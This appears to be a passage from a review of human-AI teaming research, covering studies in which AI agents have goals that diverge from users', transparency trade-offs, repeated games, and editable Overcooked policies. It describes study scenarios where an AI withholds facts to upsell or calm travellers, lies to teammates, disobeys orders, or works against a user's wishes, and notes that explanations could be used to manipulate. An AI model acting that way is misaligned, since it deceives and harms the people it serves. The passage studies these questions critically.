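In the other three scenarios, the AI had information the participant wanted and a reason to hide it. In one, a customer in an online shop asks whether a mid-range laptop will do. The AI knows that it will, because the customer doesn't play games, but its goal is to sell more expensive models. In another, an AI at an airport kiosk represents a health organization and knows that travel restrictions are stricter than announced, but it aims to keep people calm. In the third, an AI assistant aims to arrange a collaboration between an entrepreneur in sustainable fashion and a software developer, who doesn't know that they have little in common.

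Cohen and colleagues call the laptop scenario "Benefits", but they are inconsistent about which of the other two is "Public Image" and which is "Emotion". They use "Public Image" for the fashion scenario in the main text and for the airport scenario in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because their discussion of the "Emotion" results mentions relationship-building, which suits the fashion scenario.

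The table gives the effects of transparency on real participants in all five scenarios.

| Scenario | Effect on outcomes | Participants' rating of the AI's truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, high-stakes | Fewer points, as many deals | Lower |
| Hiring, low-stakes | More points, as many deals | Lower |
| "Benefits" (laptop) | The scoring model saw more goals achieved and greater financial benefit | Lower |
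| "Public Image" | The scoring model saw more goals achieved, participants slightly fewer | No clear effect reported |
| "Emotion" | The scoring model and participants both saw more goals achieved | Lower |

In the laptop conversations, when the AI showed its reasoning, the scoring model rated it as more truthful but customers rated it as less truthful. Both ratings could be right. An AI that writes "if I don't mention this, the customer may buy the better model" and then answers honestly has still revealed a motive to mislead. A customer who trusts it less has understood its interests correctly, but is too distrustful if they reject its honest advice and buy the expensive laptop. The ratings don't show whether customers were too distrustful, and purchases would be a better test.

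Cohen and colleagues call this a transparency trade-off. Showing the AI's reasoning can help communication but also make people more aware that its intentions differ from theirs. They conclude that designers should adjust transparency to the setting instead of maximizing it. But lower trust is a drawback only if the AI deserved more trust, and in the laptop scenario the AI had a reason to lie.

### Simulated people reacted differently

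The researchers also ran the conversations with GPT-4o playing both the AI and the human. They gave the simulated humans high or low levels of two personality traits, extraversion and agreeableness. (They report 2,000 conversations, although the design they describe, with five scenarios, five AI settings, four personalities and ten runs of each, gives 1,000. They may have counted high and low settings separately.)

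In the simulated hiring negotiations, personality mattered most and transparency had little effect. Agreeable candidates earned fewer points in both versions. Among real participants, the AI's traits mattered more than personality, and transparency mattered most. In the laptop scenario, transparency lowered the scoring model's ratings of truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit when GPT-4o played the customer, but raised all three when a person did. A designer who tested only simulated customers would have hidden the AI's reasoning, even though showing it raised these ratings with real people.

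The difference in the effect of personality is less convincing. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, and only two of those were in the "Emotion" scenario, so the user study could hardly have detected an effect of agreeableness. GPT-4o also received its personality as a blunt list that included lines about avoiding social interaction and preferring to work alone, while real introverts vary much more.

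### Thirteen people per group

All these results come from small groups. Each scenario had 58 participants. According to the power analysis, the high- and low-transparency groups needed 13 people each, and the groups for the other four traits needed 8 each. These add up to 58, so probably only about 13 people in each scenario talked to an AI that hid its reasoning.

Cohen and colleagues aimed for 80 percent power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. That takes 64 people per group, and with 13 the power is roughly 25 percent. Five scenarios with 13 people each make 65, so they may have meant the calculation to cover all the scenarios together. But the paper analyzes the scenarios separately, and the direction of the effect changes between them.

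The analysis adds further uncertainty. A program searched the data for a network of causes and effects and gave each link a weight, and the researchers reported links with weights above 0.1 or below -0.1. They call these effects significant in one figure, although they explain that the method doesn't test individual links for significance. For comparison, in a sample of 58 people, the correlation between two unrelated measures is above 0.1 or below -0.1 about 45 percent of the time. The study covers dozens of measures, so some of its links are almost certainly due to chance.

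Truthfulness ratings were lower in four of the five scenarios, and this result is harder to dismiss because each scenario had different participants. The reversal in points between the two hiring versions needs replication because it is based on a single comparison in each version.

### Messages in repeated games

Participants in these conversations dealt with the AI only once. In a repeated game, a player can compare each message with what the AI does next, and may stop helping the AI if it breaks a promise.

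Suppose two players each earn 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A player who cooperates alone gets nothing, and the other gets 5. In a single round, "I will cooperate if you do" isn't credible, because the speaker earns 5 points by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it. Now suppose another round follows with probability γ, and that a player who breaks the promise will never get cooperation again. Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it if

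3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ / (1 − γ)

which holds when γ is at least 1/2. The message is still cheap talk, but it tells the partner which of many possible arrangements the speaker has in mind, and the prospect of later rounds gives the speaker a reason to stick to it.

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, 2018) presented an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with the ability to send signals. The study measured how it played a variety of two-player repeated games in which each player has its own payoffs, so the players' goals diverge. The algorithm cooperated with people and with other algorithms at levels that rivaled cooperation between humans. This result is for the whole algorithm, so it doesn't show how much the signals contributed. Other research on people has found that cheap talk increases cooperation in repeated interactions, which makes it plausible that the signals mattered.

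With a proposal such as "let's take turns", the AI tells its partner what to do and what to expect in return. The partner doesn't need to know what the AI earns, and can soon see whether it keeps to the proposal. The AI's displayed reasoning in the hiring study may reveal more about its interests, but a candidate who negotiates once has no later round in which to check it.

### Explaining a refusal and explaining a lie

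Conflict can also appear in a single act, such as an AI teammate refusing an order. Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, asked 156 people online to respond to scenarios in which a human or AI teammate did something questionable and sometimes explained it. Explanations raised trust in an AI that had disobeyed a human's order but lowered trust in one that had lied to humans. Participants judged descriptions and did not play with the AI, so the experiment measured perceptions of trust and effectiveness, not teamwork.

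The difference may arise because disobedience is more ambiguous than a lie. An AI that leaves a building against orders may be faulty, selfish or right about the danger, and the explanation "the ceiling was about to collapse" suggests a goal the human shares. Explaining a lie, however, confirms that the AI misled its teammate on purpose, and the teammate has reason to doubt an explanation from an AI that has just lied.

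Apologies and denials don't seem to work much better than reasons. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, people did a team task with a simulated AI teammate that acted unethically and then apologized or denied it. Their comments in focus groups afterwards suggested that neither response had repaired trust, though they would still rely on the AI to do its tasks. They could apparently separate the AI's competence from its intentions, which players also have to do in the search game with fires and potions.

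An AI teammate's later behavior may help more than its explanations. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes an experiment in which teams of two participants and a person posing as an AI completed three missions. Unethical acts lowered nearly every measure of trust in the AI, but by the third mission trust had returned to its level in the first. The experiment concerned ethics, not separate rewards, so it is only indirect evidence about teammates with divergent goals.

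An AI teammate can work against the user's goal without lying or refusing a request. In the fact-checking study by Attig and colleagues, which didn't test explanations, one chatbot simplified the text against the user's wishes. If it had displayed the message "I am also going to simplify your text", the user would have known about the conflict but still got the wrong text.

### A higher joint score can hide a loss

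An explanation that changes the result may have helped the two players coordinate, or it may have won one of them a better deal. A study needs both players' individual scores to tell which happened, as the low-stakes hiring game shows. Suppose that without an explanation the two agree on 110,000 dollars and June 1. The other rows show deals that an explanation might lead to instead.

| Deal | AI's points | Candidate's points | Joint score (sum) |
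|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000, June 1 | 3,000 | 3,800 | 6,800 |
| $115,000, August 1 | 3,900 | 4,500 | 8,400 |
| $105,000, June 1 | 4,500 | 2,300 | 6,800 |
| $105,000, August 1 | 6,900 | 1,500 | 8,400 |

The deal in the second row leaves both players better off, so the explanation has improved coordination. In the third row, the explanation has only moved 1,500 points from the candidate to the AI. The last row has the highest possible joint score, so it would look like a success in a study that reported only that score, even though the candidate has lost more than half their points.

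### The case for exposing the conflict

People can't make a good trade without some idea of what the other side wants. A candidate who doesn't know that the AI wants a late start may insist on June 1 to gain 800 points and never learn that the AI would have given up more than that in salary for a later date. The AI bargains for its own points whether or not the candidate knows about the conflict.

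Revealing the AI's goal also protects people from relying on the wrong partner. In the laptop scenario, knowing the goal gives the customer a good reason to ask more questions or check the answer elsewhere. An explanation that works would be expected to lower trust. In the hiring conversations, people who trusted the AI less still made as many deals. This gives little support to the fear that openness will drive people away from useful agreements, though the groups were too small to rule it out.

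### The case that explanations serve the AI's side

People tend to follow advice that comes with a reason, whether or not the adviser shares their interests. *Let people fail!* (2024) compared a computer and a humanoid robot that both suggested moves to people learning a task. People relied more on the robot's suggestions when it justified them with adaptive explanations than with standard ones. Adaptive explanations were also significantly more persuasive from the robot than from the computer (p = 0.038).

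In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), a robot explained a strategy to its human partner before they played together, using one of several formats, such as images of landmarks. The format significantly affected how often people followed the strategy. The agents in both studies were there to help, so following them did no harm. An AI with its own score could use the same methods to choose whichever wording got the most agreement.

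An AI teammate could pursue its own objective without lying. In Rescue or Collect, a truthful announcement from the AI leads both players to the outcome the AI prefers. An AI hiring manager could likewise give only the true reasons that favor a low salary. Cohen and colleagues warn that displayed reasoning can make an AI seem open while hiding its intent, and that their findings could help people build manipulative systems as well as trustworthy ones.

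How much a listener should learn from an explanation depends on how easily an AI with other goals could have given the same one. By Bayes' rule,

new odds that the AI shares my goal = old odds × P(explanation | shared goal) / P(explanation | different goal)

Suppose a participant thinks the AI is equally likely to share their goal or have a different one. An AI with the same goal would say "this route is best for both of us" 80 percent of the time. If an AI with a different goal would say so just as often, the claim should not change the participant's estimate. If the program checks the claim before displaying it, so that an AI with a different goal can make it only 10 percent of the time, the odds that the AI shares the participant's goal rise to 8 to 1. The wording and the participant's feeling of having understood may be the same in both cases.

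A study can test whether the trust is deserved by having the AI make some proposals that are good for the participant and some that are bad. Suppose there are equally many of each, a good one gains the participant 10 points, a bad one loses 10, and people accept 60 percent of both kinds without an explanation. If an explanation raises acceptance to 80 percent of both, trust has gone up, but the participant's average gain is still zero. If people instead accept 90 percent of the good proposals and 30 percent of the bad ones, they gain an average of 3 points per proposal. Overall acceptance would still be 60 percent, so a count of accepted proposals would not show this improvement.

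## Does it help if the human can answer the AI or change its behaviour?

Being able to tell a good proposal from a bad one helps a participant only if they can refuse the bad one. If the AI acts without asking, the participant may understand exactly what it is about to do and still have no better move. Some researchers have therefore let people rewrite the AI's rules, adjust its settings or send it messages. The people and AIs in the experiments below shared a goal, so the experiments don't test control over a partner with different interests.

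### One kitchen, two strategies

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) use a publicly available Overcooked AI to demonstrate the problem. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, players walk around a central counter, and the human wanted to pass ingredients across it so that nobody had to walk far. But after the human put down the first ingredient, the AI stood still for about 80 percent of the remaining game, and the team scored 0. The AI's strategy was for both players to circle the counter clockwise, each fetching their own ingredients. When a human went along with this, the team scored 40 points, which is still low.

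The human could have learned from an explanation of the AI's policy to start walking, which was worth 40 points, but the explanation wouldn't have made the AI pick up what the human had left on the counter. Although the two shared a goal and differed only in strategy, the human had to change strategy because the AI couldn't.

The effect of such rigidity on scores is easier to see in a second kitchen, Optional Collaboration, where a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30. Two scripted players score 306 in total when they cook separately and 408 when they pass each other ingredients, even though passing takes time. Paleja and colleagues also trained an AI by Fictitious Co-Play, which pairs it with many artificial partners of varying skill. It scored about 295 in simulation, close to the score for cooking separately. The researchers suspect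 that it learned not to rely on its partners because about a third of those it trained with moved at random.

### A policy short enough to edit

Paleja and colleagues trained a second AI whose whole policy is a decision tree, so that people could change its strategy. The tree branches on yes-or-no questions about 13 features of the kitchen, such as what each player is holding and whether a pot is ready. Each path ends in a leaf, which gives the probabilities of actions such as "get an onion".

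Reinforcement learning improves a policy by many small adjustments, but a yes-or-no question has nothing in between to adjust. During training, each question therefore also has a soft answer between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of features, w gives their weights, b is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the output switches from no to yes. The program uses the soft version to calculate the adjustments, but the AI acts on a version that uses one feature and outputs yes or no.

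Large trees are easier to train than small ones, so the researchers started with 256 leaves and then removed every branch the game could never reach. For example, if a tree has already tested that the pot is full, a later branch for an empty pot can never be reached. This left a tree with two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other, without changing what the AI did. A tree with two leaves contains a single test, so it is easy to read, but an AI using it can't adapt much to its partner.

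After each game, participants in the editing group could add or remove questions in the tree, change which feature a question tested, and change the actions at a leaf or their probabilities. The tree could be up to four questions deep, and editing had no time limit.

The study had 50 participants in five groups of 10. Each person played four games in Optional Collaboration and four in Forced Coordination, where a barrier forces the players to pass each other everything. The researchers told them to aim for their best score in the fourth game.

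| Group | The AI's policy | Between games |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The participant viewed and edited the tree |
| Self-updating | Tree | The AI retrained for five minutes on a model of the participant's play, then displayed its tree |
| Viewing | Fixed tree | The participant viewed the tree |
| No view | The same fixed tree | A pause |
| Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed neural network | A pause |

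### Reading the tree and rewriting it

The viewing group and the no-view group played with the same AI, so comparing them shows what understanding alone adds. Seeing the tree brought no measurable gain in either kitchen, even though the viewing group could study it between games. In the 2021 Minecraft study, participants had a tree on the screen while they played, which slowed the experts down.

Editing helped in Optional Collaboration. The editing group scored significantly higher than the viewing group in the last game, and improved significantly between the first game and the fourth (p < 0.01). But the group whose AI retrained itself also improved (p < 0.01), so a partner can get better without the human editing it.

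No group improved significantly in Forced Coordination. The editing group's scores dropped after the first game and recovered in the last. Paleja and colleagues compare this to human teams that struggle before they settle into a routine. A simpler explanation is that some edits made the AI worse, and participants had only three chances to edit it.

The neural network, which nobody could read, did best overall. In Forced Coordination, participants' best scores with it were significantly higher than those of all four tree groups, although several people in the editing group beat the network's best score in their third or fourth game. In Optional Collaboration, the network did significantly better than every tree group except the editing group. Scores in Optional Collaboration stayed well below the 408 points that scripted players who shared ingredients earned.

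The network was better than the tree from the start, so these results don't show that being readable makes an AI a worse partner. With the artificial partners from training, the network scored 403 in Forced Coordination and 295 in Optional Collaboration, while the tree scored 315 and 171. The researchers couldn't train a readable policy that played as well as the network. Editing may have helped partly because the tree had so much room for improvement.

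With 10 people per group, a comparison has 80 percent power only for differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect of viewing the tree. The benefit of editing may not extend to everyone, because most participants were engineering students, and participants who already knew decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration. Ratings of the interface varied widely and averaged 58, on a scale where the researchers count scores above 75 as good and below 35 as poor.

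### Settings instead of rules

A few settings are easier to change than a decision tree. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an Overcooked partner with the reward

team reward + w₁ × (soups it delivers) + w₂ × (onions it puts in a pot) + w₃ × (soups it puts in a dish)

The researchers drew new weights at random for each training game and showed them to the AI, so it learned to behave differently when the weights changed. Participants controlled two settings, one for onions and one for dishing up and delivering soup, and could set each to discourage (−1), neutral (0) or encourage (1).

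Each of 116 people played in two kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with an AI partner they could adjust, three with one whose fixed settings they could see, and three with one whose settings were hidden. They then chose a partner for a tenth round. People earned a bonus for each soup, so they and the AI had the same goal.

McDonald and Gonzalez used a statistical model to compare participants' ratings of the partners at the same score. When the settings were fixed but visible, participants rated the partner 1.8 steps more predictable on a 21-step scale than when the settings were hidden, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. When participants chose the settings themselves, they rated the partner 2.1 steps higher for predictability, 1.6 for effectiveness and 1.4 for enjoyment than when the settings were hidden. They were also most likely to choose the adjustable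 partner for the final round. If a partner seemed not to follow its settings, its ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment fell more when participants had chosen those settings.

These ratings don't show that control raised the score, and participants often didn't choose the best settings. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some indication that people will give up points for a predictable partner. But each person had only three rounds in each kitchen to try settings, so many may not have known which ones scored best.

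### Telling a partner about walls it can't see

Participants in these two studies changed the AI between games. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) let people answer the AI during the game. The game was a digital version of Gnomes at Night, a board game with a different maze on each side of an upright board. Two players take turns moving a single token through a 9 by 9 grid to reach a treasure. Each player sees only the walls on their own side, and only those walls block their moves. The players share a goal because both get the same reward, but only one of them can see the treasure in each round.

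The AI reduces every message to one of nine flags. Five stand for moves (up, down, left, right and stay), and the others for acceptance, rejection, a question and no message. A language model, GPT-3.5, assigns the flag. A planner then simulates 100 games before each move, and decides which moves to explore further by the value

T/N + √2 × √(log M / N)

T is the total reward from simulated games that used the move, N is the number of those games, and M is the number of games that reached the position before the move. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves the planner has rarely tried.

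The planner doesn't know the human's walls, so it initially assumes that the human can move in any direction. It then uses the flags as follows:

- If the human rejects a suggested move, the planner records that the human can't make that move from that square and leaves it out of later simulations.
- If the human asks the AI for a move, the AI makes it only if it ties for best in the simulations.
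- If a wall on the AI's side blocks the requested move, the AI says so, which tells the human about a wall they can't see.
- If the human asks a question, the language model answers it using the current state of the game.

After choosing its own move, the AI can suggest the human's next one. If it suggests moving right and the human replies that there is a wall, the AI looks for another route instead of repeating the suggestion. The human can inform the AI and object to its suggestions, but can't order it to make a move it rates as worse.

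Chen and colleagues recruited 150 people, who played five rounds with another person, a communicating AI, or a silent AI that used the same planner. Pairs with the communicating AI needed fewer turns than pairs with the silent one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was significant (p < 0.05). The p-value is probably too small, because the published statistics imply that the analysis treated 630 rounds as independent, although each pair played five of them. The silent condition removed messages in both directions, so the study can't show whether the AI's suggestions or the human's answers helped more.

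In the exceptional round, a long wall on the human's side blocked all access to the treasure. Human pairs did much better in this round than either kind of human-AI pair. Chen and colleagues suggest that it required planning several moves ahead, but a flag can express only one. The AI also misread some messages. When the researchers tested the language model on conversations between people, it chose the right flag 74 percent of the time. By the end of the games, the AI's record of the human's maze contained some walls that did not exist.

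### A message channel that people hardly used

Two-way messages did not help in a real-time game. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants made burgers with an AI based on GPT-4o mini, for a shared score. The analysis covered 68 people in four groups, in which both players, only the human, only the AI or neither could send messages. The AI wrote its own messages of up to ten words, and participants chose from 11 prepared ones. Everyone played three games with a version of the AI that modeled the human's habits and three with a version that didn't.

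The table gives each group's average best score, averaged over the two versions of the AI.

| Who could send messages | People | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 | 179 |
| Only the human | 17 | 172 |
| Only the AI | 17 | 169 |
| Both | 16 | 164 |

Zhang and colleagues report that communication significantly affected the score. The top and bottom groups differ by about 15 points, the value of the least valuable burger. The groups are so small that the order of those in between could easily be due to chance.

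There was little dialogue in this study. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average, and said that this added to their workload. They cooked with the keyboard but had to use the mouse to send a message. Many also found it hard to pay attention to the AI's messages, though some said they saved them from repeating its work. The study is therefore better evidence that people rarely use a slow message channel under time pressure than that two-way dialogue harms teamwork.

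Several differences could explain why messages helped in the maze and not in the burger kitchen. Players in the maze took turns, so they didn't lose any turns by typing. They could also tell their partner about things the partner couldn't see, while both cooks could see the whole kitchen.

### Reviewing the game afterwards

Another way to avoid time pressure is to discuss the game once it is over. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* describes a tool that records a Minecraft game in which a human and an AI build a house together. Afterwards, the human can replay both players' views side by side, with markers on a timeline where the AI's decisions changed, and question GPT-4 in a chat window. For example, if the AI kept chopping wood when the human already had enough, the human can ask which part of its decision tree the AI was following. GPT-4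 answers from a description of the mission, a log of events and the time at which the human stopped the replay, without seeing the videos.

The paper proposes an evaluation but doesn't report one. Participants would build three houses, with or without the tool between games. The researchers could also add faults to the AI's perception, decisions or actions to see whether people work out what went wrong. Until someone runs this study, there is no evidence that the tool helps people understand the AI or play better. The replay lets people learn about the AI but not change it, although the paper suggests that researchers could later use the chat transcript to change the AI's policy.

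Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, tested mission reviews with 66 people who supervised two simulated self-driving vehicles on two search missions. Participants took over when a vehicle got stuck and corrected its mistakes in marking objects. The vehicles had no goals of their own. Between the missions, an experimenter told everyone what they should have done at four moments in the first. One group only heard this, another also watched a recording, and a third watched a recording that highlighted hazards, the vehicles' status and the participant's own steering.

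Performance improved in the second mission, with no significant difference between the groups. Everyone had a review, so practice alone might explain the improvement. The annotated recording led to a greater improvement in situation awareness, which here means knowing what each vehicle is doing and will do next. This advantage was clearest among people who started with low awareness. Several of the studies of explanations during play also found that people understood more without performing better.

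A review between games can be longer and more detailed than a message during play, and it can correct a misunderstanding that would cause trouble in every game. But it helps only if the players play again and the same lesson applies. None of these studies compared reviews and messages fairly, which would require giving the same explanation to one group during play and to another between games, with equal practice and equal breaks.

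### Does control settle a conflict of goals?

Any change that raises a score shared by a human and an AI is good for both, but when their goals diverge, being able to change the AI's behaviour may only let the human take more. In the low-stakes hiring game, for example, a job candidate who could rewrite the AI manager's policy to accept any offer would ask for 120,000 dollars and a June 1 start.

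| Outcome | Candidate's points | AI's points | Joint score (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible deal: $110,000, June 1 | 3,800 | 3,000 | 6,800 |
| Candidate controls the AI: $120,000, June 1 | 6,800 | 0 | 6,800 |
| Trade that benefits both: $115,000, August 1 | 4,500 | 3,900 | 8,400 |

With full control, the candidate gets 3,000 more points than under the possible deal, all of which the AI loses. This would look like a great success in a study that reported only the human's score. The trade produces 1,600 more points in total, but a candidate with full control has no reason to look for it.

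Human control can also raise the joint score. In Rescue or Collect, the joint score is 11 when both players collect. A human who could make the AI rescue would raise it to 14, though the AI's own score would still fall from 8 to 4. In both games, the human gets the outcome they want because they control the AI, whether or not the joint score rises.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the AI's points represent. If they are only numbers in an experiment, nobody is worse off when the AI scores less, and the AI may be right to do what the human wants. But the manager's points stand for an employer's interests, and an employer would not let job candidates edit its negotiating software, even if this worked well for the candidates.

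Letting the human answer the AI without controlling it leaves room for a compromise, but it also lets the human mislead the AI. The planner in Gnomes at Night treats every rejection as true. If the players were looking for different treasures, the human's answers would be cheap talk too, because the human could invent a wall to keep the token away from the AI's treasure and the AI would plan around it.

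A fair test would start every group with the same AI and give them the same number of games. Some participants would get no explanation, some would get only an explanation, and some could also reply, with the AI changing its plan only if this improved its own expected score. Another group could edit the AI directly. A last group would play with AIs that other participants had edited, to separate the benefit of having a better partner from the benefit of having edited it oneself. Every group would play with both shared and divergent goals, and the test would record the human's and the AI's scores separately. If editing raised the human's score and lowered the AI's, the human would have imposed a goal on the AI, whereas a rise in both scores from replies would mean the two had found a better arrangement.
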